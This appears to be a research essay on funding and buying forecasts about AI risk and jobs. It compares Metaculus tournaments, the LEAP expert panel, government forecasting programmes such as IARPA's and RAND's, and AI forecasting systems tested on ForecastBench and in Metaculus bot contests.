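On that page, the median forecast has total US employment 0.5% lower in 2030 than in 2025, and 4% lower in 2035. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects growth of about 3% over a decade. Metaculus attributes most of the gap to AI, partly because the government's projection already allows for an ageing population and partly because the Pros' explanations centre on AI. That is plausible, but the forecasters may also expect a recession or less immigration. Metaculus has therefore asked for the same forecasts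 assuming that AI stops improving and, separately, assuming that the economy keeps growing. The forecast that assumes AI stalls will be the better guide to AI's effect on employment, though it too may include the effects of whatever caused the stall.

### Who pays for the contests

Prize money is a small part of what a tournament costs, because somebody has to write the questions, settle them and keep the site running for years. Open Philanthropy gave Metaculus $2.75 million for this kind of work in April 2024, according to the funder's *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)*. That is nearly 80 times the prize pool of the jobs tournament. Metaculus is a public benefit corporation, a company with a declared social purpose, and also sells forecasting services to clients. It launched the jobs forecasts in partnership with Renaissance Philanthropy and the Schultz Family Foundation, but did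 not say in its announcement what either contributed.

Its other contests in 2026 offered little prize money for forecasts of AI risk. Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* had a $58,000 pool, but the prizes went to people who build AI forecasters, and OpenAI and Anthropic donated the use of their models. (Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus Forecasting Tournaments* records an earlier grant of $532,400 for tournaments that compare language models with people.) Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* offered $10,000 for questions on politics, AI, international affairs and culture. It ranked people on their forecasts as of January 17, so they had no financial reason to update them afterwards. The Metaculus Cup, held three times a year, has a $5,000 pool for questions about current events.

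### A standing panel of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute chose whom to invite to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) instead of waiting for volunteers. LEAP, whose 62% forecast of a major AI disaster opened this report, started in June 2025, and the institute plans to survey the same people for three years.

Murphy and colleagues describe the selection. They wanted people whom a policymaker might consult, so they listed highly cited computer scientists, authors of top-rated papers at AI conferences, economists who study technology, staff of well-funded AI companies and researchers at policy institutes. They added people from *Time* magazine's lists of influential figures in AI and let members recommend others. From lists of about 4,000 candidates, they ended up with 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys:

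| Group | Members |
|---|---|
| AI policy | 119 |
| Computer science | 76 |
| AI industry | 76 |
| Economics | 68 |

Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions.

Fewer than one in ten candidates took part, so those who did may differ from the rest. The clearest difference was in ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI catastrophe. About 28% of the experts who answered the first survey had such ties, compared with 14% of those invited. Staff of the top AI companies were underrepresented, at 8% instead of 18%. Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to the underrepresented groups and found the results hardly changed. This suggests that those two imbalances had little effect, but weighting can't show whether the AI company staff who declined know something that the ones who answered don't.

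Panelists can win accuracy prizes, based on proper scoring rules, on top of their fees. They can also win prizes for well-argued reasons, which people and language models judge by criteria that the institute keeps secret so that nobody can tailor entries to them. The median expert spent at least 44 minutes on a survey, or about $230 an hour. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes for half the fee, or about $56 an hour. Superforecasters were also nearly twice as likely to write more than 100 words in support of an answer.

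If every member completed a survey, the fees would come to about $73,000, of which $56,500 would go to the experts. Each survey has five or six questions, so the fees would be at most $12,000 to $15,000 a question, before prizes and staff costs. A sponsor who hired only the 60 superforecasters at the same rates would pay about $900 a question. The paper doesn't give the amounts that Open Philanthropy and Craig Falls contributed.

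Whether the experts are worth the extra money depends on the question. In the first three surveys, experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, and the four groups of experts hardly differed from one another. But experts and superforecasters were far apart on extinction risk in the study of conditional trees, so a sponsor can't assume that one group's forecasts will match the other's. Experts may also be worth paying because officials are more likely to listen to them.

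The panel's experts also disagreed widely. The median expert expects AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024, but a quarter of the experts say 9% or less and another quarter say 30% or more. Across the questions that allowed such a breakdown, about half of the total uncertainty came from differences between experts and the rest from each expert's own doubts.

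### Forecasts of catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute's ninth survey, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, covered events that no market prices well. The institute's experts consider a major AI disaster 62% likely by 2050, and the survey asked when it would happen if it does. On that condition, experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that it would happen by 2035 and a 25% chance by 2031. Multiplying these by the experts' 62% gives roughly a 30% chance of a disaster by 2035 and 15% by 2031. These figures are rough because multiplying medians is not exact, but they are more useful than the 62% for planning a budget. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or cyberattacks.

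The survey also asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Forecasters answered once on the assumption that AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and once on the assumption that it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. The median expert gave these answers:

| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
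|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute summarises the difference as a fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. With rapid progress, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and attributes about two-thirds of that risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share is about 30%.

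An accuracy prize for a forecast about 2100 would come too late to matter, so the value of these forecasts depends on the reasons given for them. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster AI progress would leave society less time to adapt, but not on whether smaller disasters would push governments into protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. A sponsor could turn that disagreement into a question that can be resolved within a few years, such as whether governments tighten their rules after the next serious AI accident.

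Other questions in the survey will be easier to check. In 2025, Americans reported nearly $21 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI. The median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The corresponding forecasts for 2026 are $25 billion and $31 billion. The FBI should publish its 2026 figure in 2027, but the institute can't know which forecast to score until 2030, when it becomes clear how fast AI has progressed.

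The panel also gave a 25% chance that at least two of the eight largest democratic economies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. An index compiled by the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, would settle that question. People might well bet on the next election in one of those countries, but a 14-year wait and a condition about AI would deter most of them from betting on this question.

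### Which to buy

The figures for the tournament below refer to the jobs tournament, and those for the panel to its first three surveys.

| | Metaculus tournament | LEAP panel |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per question | About $380 in prizes | Up to $12,000–$15,000 in fees |
| Costs not counted | Pro Forecasters' fees, staff, the website | Prizes, recruitment, staff |
| Expertise | Anyone who signs up, plus five Pros | 339 chosen experts and 60 superforecasters |
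| Reasons | Optional, except for the Pros | Collected with every forecast |
| Speed | Forecasts can change any day | A new survey about every six weeks |
| Incentive | Beating other forecasters, with most of the money paid in 2031 and 2036 | A fee for answering, plus prizes for accuracy and reasons |

The tournament costs less partly because it relies on unpaid work and on a website that a foundation paid to develop. A sponsor without access to either would have to pay for both. The panel's fees also cover hundreds of written explanations for each question, in addition to the forecasts.

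A tournament is better for questions that settle within a few years and need frequent updating. When the US government restricted two Anthropic models just after the ninth survey closed, forecasters on Metaculus could have updated their forecasts within the hour, but the panel could not do so until the institute asked again. A panel is better for distant or very unlikely events, because a prize for the best score gives people little reason to think about a one-in-a-thousand risk, or even rewards them for calling it zero.

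Prize tournaments and paid panels have both forecast employment. Murphy and colleagues found that the median expert expected white-collar jobs to grow by only 2% between January 2025 and December 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. The Metaculus forecast for 2030 is also well below trend, but it covers all workers, so the two forecasts can't be used to check each other. Asking both groups the same question about bookkeepers would cost little more than either organisation already spends, and government figures in 2031 would show which group had come closer.

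## Government forecasting programmes

American intelligence agencies paid for the contest that gave the superforecasters on the LEAP panel their title. Agencies have mostly bought forecasts for their own analysts, usually through research projects with an end date, though governments seem well placed to buy forecasts that anyone can use. A government can tax all ten hospital groups that would benefit from an estimate of AI outages, so none of them can wait for the others to pay.

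### The Pentagon's market

In 2003 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, developed the Policy Analysis Market, where people would have traded futures on geopolitical events. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) traces it to the demand for agencies to share more information after the September 11, 2001 attacks. A market suits that purpose because an analyst who knows something can move the price without first persuading her superiors or a rival agency.

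Members of Congress were outraged. Servan-Schreiber recalls that opponents thought it wrong to let people bet on national security and said the market could even help terrorists. Some defenders, including the economist Justin Wolfers, answered that forecasts needed real money to work. DARPA shut the project down almost at once. Servan-Schreiber and Wolfers then ran a football contest in which play money did about as well as real money, which suggests that the Pentagon could have run its market with play money.

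### A market for people with clearances

In 2010 IARPA and an office under the Director of National Intelligence started a prediction market on the intelligence agencies' classified network. Only government employees and contractors with top-secret clearance could trade, and they traded points instead of dollars to avoid conflicts of interest. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that about 4,300 people made roughly 190,000 forecasts on the market.

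IARPA develops new methods but does not run them permanently, so it needed another agency to take over the market. The National Intelligence Council, which advises the Director of National Intelligence, took it over but later returned it to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that operating a finished system was outside their mandate, and the funding ran out in 2020. One official told Samotin and colleagues that 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had cited the market over its lifetime. That is at most one report for every 9,500 forecasts.

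Samotin and colleagues say the market's forecasts were more accurate than those in traditional intelligence reports. The commentary *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* (2019), a reply to a 2018 study by Stastny and Lehner, gives reasons for doubt. Traders could revise their forecasts as news came in and found out clearly whether they had been right. An analyst often has to give an official an immediate answer, with no chance to update it. The traders had also chosen to take part, so they probably liked putting numbers on things and were good at it. Some of the market's lead may therefore have come from who was trading and when, though this doesn't show that the reports were better.

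### IARPA's tournament

IARPA's forecasting tournament, officially the Aggregative Contingent Estimation programme, began in 2010 and collected forecasts from 2011 to 2015. Several university teams answered the same questions about world events, hundreds in all, and IARPA scored the probabilities they submitted. The Good Judgment Project's rivals included a George Mason University team with Robin Hanson among its members, and researchers from Michigan and MIT, according to the forum discussion *What was the result of the IARPA prediction contest (2010-2015)?*

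Tetlock and Dan Gardner write in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the Good Judgment Project beat IARPA's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. It beat the rival universities by between 30% and 70%, and IARPA dropped the other teams after two years.

These percentages are ambiguous. The person who started the forum discussion asks whether "10% better" means a Brier score 10% lower. Suppose the control group scored 0.20. If "60% better" means that the project's score was 60% lower, the project scored 0.08. If it means that the control group's score was 60% higher than the project's, the project scored 0.125. Either would be a large improvement, but the difference would matter to a sponsor who wants to know how much accuracy the money bought.

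The tournament's experiments are probably more useful to later sponsors than its rankings. The project randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams, so keener volunteers couldn't choose the training and inflate its apparent effect. In one study, untrained forecasters were 36% more accurate than random guessing and those with an hour of training were 41% more accurate, according to *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review by the foreign-policy group fp21. If those figures refer to Brier scores, training reduced forecasters' error by about 8% (from 64% of the guesser's error to 59%). The gain is small, but an hour of training is very cheap to provide.

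Another experiment compared individuals, teams and markets. Markets did better at the start of short questions, and teams did better on longer ones. Most questions about AI risk take a long time to settle, which favours polling a team over opening a market, though the tournament's longer questions were still far shorter than one that settles in 2050. fp21 also reports that professionals with expertise in a region forecast events there no better than other professionals. If the same held for AI, a sponsor could hire superforecasters at LEAP's lower rate without losing accuracy. But expertise may matter more for AI, because anyone can read a country's news, whereas a specialist in, say, how AI models fail in testing may know relevant things that other forecasters don't.

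The project gave each volunteer gift cards worth about $150 for a year of forecasting, less than a tenth of what LEAP pays an expert, so a thousand forecasters cost about $150,000 a year. The programmes' total costs are much harder to find. The history of American programmes by Ciocca and colleagues has a table of 14 of them, with agencies, dates and descriptions but no budgets.

A private client wants only the best forecast, so it would have had no reason to pay for much of this work, such as the control groups that the experiments needed. The results are also public, so Metaculus, the Forecasting Research Institute and others can now recruit by track record and pool forecasts with a tuned formula without having paid for the research that showed these methods work.

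### Did amateurs beat analysts who had secrets?

The evidence does not fully support the best-known claim about the tournament, that superforecasters beat professional intelligence analysts by 30% even though the analysts could read classified material. Servan-Schreiber repeated the claim in July 2026.

Ciocca and colleagues claim instead that the Good Judgment Project as a whole beat the classified market by 25–30%, citing an interview Tetlock gave to the website Edge in August 2015. In Oliver's discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a participant who "triple-checked" the comparison reports that the winning forecast pooled thousands of ordinary volunteers with several dozen superforecasters, so the comparison was not between superforecasters alone and the analysts.

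A weighted pool of lightly paid volunteers beat a play-money market of people with security clearances by 25–30% on the same questions. The market had thousands of members, but only several hundred traded regularly. The comparison used the market's prices, not analysts' written judgments, so it doesn't show that the volunteers were more accurate than those judgments.

The volunteers' lead over the analysts is still remarkable, but it doesn't show that secret information is useless. A forum discussion of the tournament's results lists other possible reasons for the gap. The volunteers received gift cards, and the project had a better formula for combining answers. Analysts may also give a fact too much weight because it is secret, which researchers call the secrecy heuristic. Nobody in the discussion could say how much each of these mattered. The discussion also notes that, according to Tetlock,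 the main documents comparing his volunteers with the analysts are classified, which makes the gap harder to explain.

For AI, the closest equivalent to a classified report is what staff at the leading companies know. The tournament gives some hope that outsiders can forecast well without that knowledge, since the volunteers had little more than the news. But the press covers elections and wars closely and may never learn of a company's internal safety tests.

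### People and machines

IARPA next tried to combine people with computers in its Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which ran from 2016 to 2020 and brought together teams from psychology, computer science and other fields. Alongside it, the agency offered prizes to outsiders for new methods in the Geopolitical Forecasting Challenge. According to the contest page on HeroX, a prize competition site, the questions would be closed-ended and cover elections, disease outbreaks and economic indicators. The first challenge ran in 2018, and Intelligence Community News reported the winners of the second in *IARPA announces Geopolitical Forecasting Challenge 2 winners* (2020).

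More information did not always improve forecasts in the experiments of this period. In one competition sponsored by the intelligence agencies, seeing a statistical model's predictions made only some participants more accurate, according to fp21. In another experiment, people with national security experience were more likely to ignore an algorithm's advice and ended up less accurate than people without that experience. IARPA also found that poor data on some topics led the models to make extreme and useless predictions. This is a serious concern for AI risk, because there are hardly any past disasters to put in a dataset.

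Two other IARPA programmes came closer to the questions a sponsor of AI forecasts would ask. Forecasting Science and Technology, which ran from 2013 to 2015, used SciCast, a George Mason University site, to forecast technical developments, partly for early warning of new weapons and of technologies that could help bioterrorists. Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings, which ran from 2017 to 2021, tested ways of forecasting what would have happened if something had gone differently, which is what the Senate committee in the licensing example needed to know. Ciocca and colleagues say it produced data that later research could use.

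### Britain, Sweden and Ukraine

The British government opened Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting tournament for officials, in April 2020, a few months before the money for the American classified market ran out. In its first year, 1,300 civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies from 41 departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts. They gave probabilities on questions such as whether China would invade Taiwan by a certain date and how far Arctic sea ice would shrink.

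Ciocca and colleagues recommend the platform as a model for the United States. They suggest that American agencies also ask for probabilities instead of running a market, put the platform in a central office and open it to allies. Their evidence of success is mainly that officials took part and that the platform was still running in 2022. Participants made only about eight forecasts each in the first year, and a few dozen superforecasters would have been an easier way to get accurate forecasts. But officials who make forecasts themselves are probably more willing to trust forecasts, and a sponsor can't get that benefit by hiring outsiders.

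The Swedish Defence Research Agency runs a newer programme, Glimt, a public forecasting poll in which 20,000 volunteers around the world give probabilities. The agency works with the Ukrainian government to pass the forecasts to Ukrainian intelligence. Servan-Schreiber, writing in July 2026, calls it the first use of a public crowd in a state's wartime decisions. Ukrainian intelligence may not act on the forecasts, but Glimt has had a named user from the start, which the American classified market did not.

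### From Foretell to RAND

Only one of these lines of work asked about AI year after year. It changed names and homes twice.

The programme began in 2020 as Foretell, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The organisers started with three possible futures for AI and US–China relations. The two countries could keep a tense balance, tensions could ease and the AI industry grow worldwide, or globalisation could break down and AI become more national. These scenarios were too broad to judge which had come true, so the organisers broke them into measurable signs, such as the level of US–China trade and the size of the Defense Department's AI grants. By October 2020 about 1,000 members were forecasting those signs, according to Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020). Their early forecasts pointed to more tension between the two countries and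 more military spending on AI research.

Some questions drew few forecasts. In November 2020, Foretell asked about the value of American semiconductor chip exports to China in the first half of 2021. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's archive records 79 forecasts from 62 people, so most of them never updated their forecast, although they had until March.

In 2022 the platform became INFER, short for Integrated Forecasting and Estimates of Risk. The University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security ran it with Cultivate Labs, a forecasting software company (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024). Ciocca and colleagues list it as a programme of the National Intelligence Council, which had announced in late 2021 that it would try crowd forecasting again, but the seed money came from Open Philanthropy. The plan was to add classified sites for government users later.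 According to INFER's *Looking back* (2023), government officials were using the crowd as a source of outside views in the programme's second year.

RAND, a non-profit research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, took over INFER in February 2024 and renamed it the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The site collected 32,565 forecasts that year. RAND recruited 50 of its best forecasters as "Pros" to work on topics its clients cared about, and the Pros beat the rest of the crowd throughout the season. RAND also hired six of the Pros to teach its own researchers.

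Earlier programmes had lacked users, but RAND's own researchers used its forecasts. *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024) lists a team studying Russian disinformation in Germany, another studying African security, and one asking how soon China could make its own advanced lithography tools, the machines that print circuits on chips. A project on human-engineered pandemics was to follow in 2025. Most of the benefits the overview describes are still in the future, though, as in "the outputs will help inform proposed policy actions".

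In its lithography project, RAND gave the same problem to its crowd and to an expert workshop. The workshop used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately, see an anonymous summary of one another's answers, and revise. The experts were slightly more accurate, according to ThinkTankWeekly's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (2026). The forecasts were for 2026 and 2030, and only those for 2026 can have been settled, so this is weak evidence for preferring either method.

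### What the archive contains

RAND has replaced the site with a read-only archive. It gives these totals for Foretell, INFER and the RAND years together:

| | Total |
|---|---|
| Forecasters | 3,433 |
| Forecasts | 200,901 |
| Written reasons | 183,752 |
| Questions published | 409 |
| Questions scored | 298 |
| Seasons | 7 |

Each question drew about 490 forecasts on average, and forecasters gave reasons for roughly nine in ten of them. But a small group made most of the forecasts. Season rankings listed 152 people in 2020, 450 in 2022 and 375 in 2023, compared with the 3,433 who ever took part.

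The RAND Forecasting Initiative's archive keeps the accuracy rankings and, for each scored question, the outcome and the history of the crowd's forecast. It leaves out the individual forecasts and the comments, so the public can no longer read the forecasters' reasons. Those reasons are more useful than the crowd's probability for distant risks, though the probability may be all that anyone needs for a question that settled long ago.

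The totals do not separate out AI questions, but at least 21 of the 298 scored questions, or 7%, were about AI. That minimum is the number of questions on which the top forecaster had scores in autumn 2024, according to the leaderboard on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Artificial Intelligence* page. The real number is higher, because the site filed other AI questions under headings such as "Global AI Race", and it asked more of them in 2025.

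The AI questions included whether OpenAI would release GPT-5 to the public in 2023 and whether Washington would expand its export controls on AI chips, cloud computing or model weights in 2025. Another was whether the federal government would enact substantive regulation of AI before 2026, which the crowd gave a 1% chance in both June and December 2025.

One question in 2022 asked what share of new AI PhDs among US residents would be Asian, Black, Hispanic or multiracial, according to Stanford University's next AI report. It's hard to see which decision the answer would have changed. The 45 people who answered gave only a 9% chance to the correct range, "more than 35". Their combined forecast had a Brier score (the squared errors added up over all five possible answers) of 1.06, worse than the 0.80 they would have scored by giving each answer 20%. One bad result in 298 is weak evidence about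 the crowd's skill.

These questions are mostly about AI competition between countries or AI legislation. A government client worried about China has good reason to ask about chips and talent, but the answers won't tell a hospital how likely AI outages are. The question about whether AI will kill millions of people was only a proposal on the site. Among the research projects, the planned work on engineered pandemics came closest to studying a catastrophe.

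### How the RAND programme ended

In May 2025 RAND still hoped the initiative would become the world's leading crowd forecasting enterprise on policy questions. Its site was taking forecasts in early December 2025, but RAND closed it in 2026. The notice on the archive says the programme "has concluded" and gives no date or reason.

Lack of funding is a plausible reason for the closure, but there is no direct evidence for it. RAND lists Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, among the philanthropic supporters of its Global and Emerging Risks division, which the initiative belonged to. The largest philanthropic forecasting fund closed in the same year. RAND could equally have decided that a public site took more effort than it was worth to its researchers.

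RAND is still interested in the method. In May 2026, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro urged intelligence analysts to add forecasting to their existing techniques in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*. The initiative also worked with Metaculus on a student contest with 21 policy questions and a top prize of $927, and on a method for linking forecasts to longer stories about the future. In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman recommend writing scenarios, breaking them into signals, turning the most informative signals into questions, and revising the scenarios as the answers come in. Foretell, the predecessor to RAND's initiative, took a similar but less complete approach in 2020. RAND now has no crowd of its own with which to use the method.

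Some of the benefit stayed with the forecasters when they moved to other work. The AI researcher Lennart Heim started forecasting on Foretell and went on to work at RAND on the computing power that advanced AI needs. In RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro*, he explains that export controls on chips rest on two forecasts, that AI systems will need a lot of computing power and that the hardware will keep improving. By his own account, forecasting also showed him the growing importance of computing power before Nvidia's share price reflected it, a benefit that a count of forecasts would not record.

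### Four-year budgets

Ciocca and colleagues list 14 American programmes, 11 of which have a closing year. Those 11 lasted a median of four years. That is normal for research, and two of the shortest were a cancelled market and a single prize contest, but it is a poor fit for AI risk. A four-year programme can't score a forecast about bookkeepers in 2031, let alone one about disasters by 2050.

| Programme | Years | What it left behind |
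|---|---|---|
| Policy Analysis Market | 2003 | A lasting political objection to betting on security |
| Classified market | 2010–2020 | 190,000 forecasts that the public cannot read |
| IARPA's tournament | 2010–2015 | Published experiments, superforecasters |
| Hybrid Forecasting Competition | 2016–2020 | Experiments on combining people with models |
| Foretell, INFER and RAND | 2020–2026 | 298 scored questions, accuracy rankings |

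The longest-running American programme, the Political Instability Task Force, does not need a crowd of forecasters. The CIA started it in 1994, and it was still running in 2022. It forecasts political instability mostly from statistics covering many countries and years. Its researchers can learn from decades of coups and civil wars, and new ones often show whether its forecasts were right. An agency that wanted forecasts of AI disasters would have to keep paying people for their judgment through years in which almost none of their forecasts could be checked.

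## Buying forecasts from AI systems

AI systems can keep forecasting for years without anyone recruiting a crowd or paying experts. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Alexander asked a system built by the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. After five minutes it returned 7%, with its reasons and 212 sources, for $8. A rival system from the start-up Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how she interpreted the question.

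Alexander estimated that a team of human superforecasters would take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars, though in a later article he said thousands. Even at the LEAP panel's modest rates, asking 60 superforecasters one question costs about $900, over a hundred times as much as the AI's answer.

### How the software reaches a number

Most AI forecasters are general models such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a scaffold, a program that takes the model through a research process. Metaculus' own bots use one of the simplest scaffolds. According to its *FutureEval Spring Results*, they search the internet, give the model a prompt of about 30 lines, run it five times and combine the answers. Following the prompt, the model writes down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one way the event could happen and one way it could fail to. The prompt also includes a reminder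 that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo.

Cassi AI's system, one of the strongest, first splits a question into parts. For a question on whether an AI-assisted cyberattack will do $1 billion of damage, the parts might be how often attacks have done that much damage and whether investigators can usually tell that the attackers used AI. The system searches for recent material on each part and discards anything irrelevant or out of date. Several models then forecast from what is left, and another model reads their reasoning and produces a final probability.

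Some systems correct that number at the end, because language models tend to hedge toward 50%. The hedge fund Bridgewater built a forecaster that makes this adjustment statistically, according to edflahavan's *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level*. For example, if events the models call 70% likely have happened 80% of the time, such a program changes each 70% to 80%.

The main advantage of AI systems over human forecasters is how much research they can do. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says a language model can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question. De Neufville works with Preseen, but a year earlier he wrote that such models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He still finds that they are overconfident at times and can't handle some web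 pages.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench is the best-known test of AI forecasters against superforecasters. Each round has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from templates and public data such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are market questions from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Dataset questions suit software because much of the work is looking up numbers and calculating how often something has happened. Market questions more often concern one-off events.

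The human forecasts in the comparison come from 39 superforecasters who forecast once, on July 21, 2024. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that the superforecasters were still ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5, which had a Brier score of 0.101.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. If Cassi's system were exactly as accurate as they were, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For Google DeepMind's system the figure was 14%, so testing on more questions might still show that the superforecasters are better. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters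 on market questions, the first named system to do so.

The institute cautions that it last asked superforecasters for forecasts in 2024, so it has to extrapolate statistically to compare them with systems that answered later questions, and that this extrapolation grows less reliable with time. The institute also says the results are more consistent with parity than with the AI systems being better.

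### A two-year-old opponent

Good Judgment, the firm that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, replied a week later in *Not So Fast*. It objected that AI systems improve every month while the human scores stay fixed. The superforecasters of 2024 had also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they normally rely heavily on discussion and updating. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute concedes the point about the date, and the evidence that teams beat individuals comes from randomised experiments.

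Good Judgment's other complaint is that AI forecasters copy market prices. ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price for each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices. Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI forecaster only matched the market and, according to its output, relied heavily on market trackers. The firm says its superforecasters consistently beat the market on the same decisions.

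Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out what copying would earn. ForecastBench publishes a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √score) after an adjustment for how hard the questions were, so that higher is better and a constant 50% earns about 50. These are the results on market questions as of August 2026:

| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
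| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who repeats the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. With so many entries, a few will beat the price by luck, so Dominus applied a stricter test that adjusts for the number of comparisons. No entry passed it, and only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. Both pass the ordinary, looser test, which Dominus argues is fair for them because other people had already singled them out. That argument works for the superforecasters, who were the only human group of their kind, but it is weaker for Cassi's system because the institute had singled it out for ranking high on many of the same questions.

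The superforecasters saw the market prices too, so the AI systems weren't alone in being able to copy them. One superforecaster wrote that a market price of 36% seemed about right. Both the superforecasters and Cassi's system beat the market price by a useful margin, if the estimates hold up. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.017 better than the market's, and Cassi's was 0.022 better. That is about what a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would gain over a market whose prices were off by 13 and 15 percentage points, respectively.

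The first two rows of the table are worrying for anyone trying to fill the gaps that markets leave. A neglected question has no market price to start from, and without one the baseline models did barely better than forecasting 50% every time. Those models lack the search tools and scaffolding that Cassi uses, so they are a poor guide to how the best systems would do, but Dominus found no equivalent comparison, with and without market prices, for outside entrants. Bridgewater's system offers some reassurance. It trailed the market on heavily traded questions, but combining its forecasts with the price beat the price alone, so it must have found something that traders had missed.

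The institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Alexander's November 19 article still relied on the July comparison, which suggests that the new results weren't out by then. Good Judgment has said that another one-off round would also go out of date. It would prefer a continuing contest on questions from decision-makers, in which both people and AI systems could update their forecasts.

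### Bots against professionals

Metaculus comes closer to such a contest. Three times a year it runs a tournament for bots and asks its Pro Forecasters to answer some of the same questions. In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 questions, and ten Pros answered 99 of these. The Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts, which addresses Good Judgment's complaint about people working alone. The bots couldn't see the Pros' answers.

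Metaculus picks the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros don't answer and treats them as a team. The team's score on a yes-or-no question that resolves "yes" is 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ Pros' probability), so zero is a tie and a negative score means the Pros did better. The table's last column converts the average score into the probability the Pros would have given the actual outcome if the bots had given it 50%.

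| Season | Bot team's score | Pros' equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | −11.3 | 56% |
| Autumn 2024 | −8.9 | 55% |
| Early 2025 | −17.7 | 60% |
| Spring 2025 | −20.0 | 61% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 50.6% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 50.1% |

The last figure comes from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Metaculus, December 1). Neither of the 2026 gaps is statistically significant, and both are uncertain because 99 questions is a small sample. In spring, the true gap could plausibly have been anywhere from 4.9 points in the Pros' favour to 2.4 points in the bots' favour.

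The best individual human forecasters are still ahead of the bots. In summer, Pros took the first four places in a combined ranking and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. A buyer also needs to choose bots carefully, since a team of all 274 summer bots scored 12 points below the Pros. A big budget doesn't seem necessary, though, since hobbyists built seven of the ten best bots in spring.

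Results are similar in the Metaculus Cup, where people and bots answer about fifty questions on current events. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and Preseen's bot came third. In July, Metaculus forecasters gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup. On August 20, with the contest nearly over, a bot named laertes was first and bots held five of the top ten places, according to de Neufville. Luck plays a large part with so few questions. Only two of the ten best humans in spring were also in the top ten partway through the summer contest, and de Neufville compares these results to exhibition matches.

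Together, the tests make it reasonable to treat the best AI systems as equal to very good human forecasters on questions that settle within a few months. Because AI forecasts cost less, a sponsor doesn't need them to be better than human ones.

### What a low price solves

In the earlier example, ten hospital groups each waited for the others to buy a $100,000 estimate of AI outages. If an AI system can produce the estimate for $8, or $2,000 including an employee's time to write the question and check the sources, each group can buy its own. Nobody has to organise a collection, so free riding no longer matters.

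AI forecasters also don't need eager bettors or money locked up for years. Running FutureSearch's system once on all 93 questions in Metaculus's jobs tournament would cost about $750 at the price Alexander paid. Rerunning it every month for four years would cost about as much as the tournament's $35,000 prize pool.

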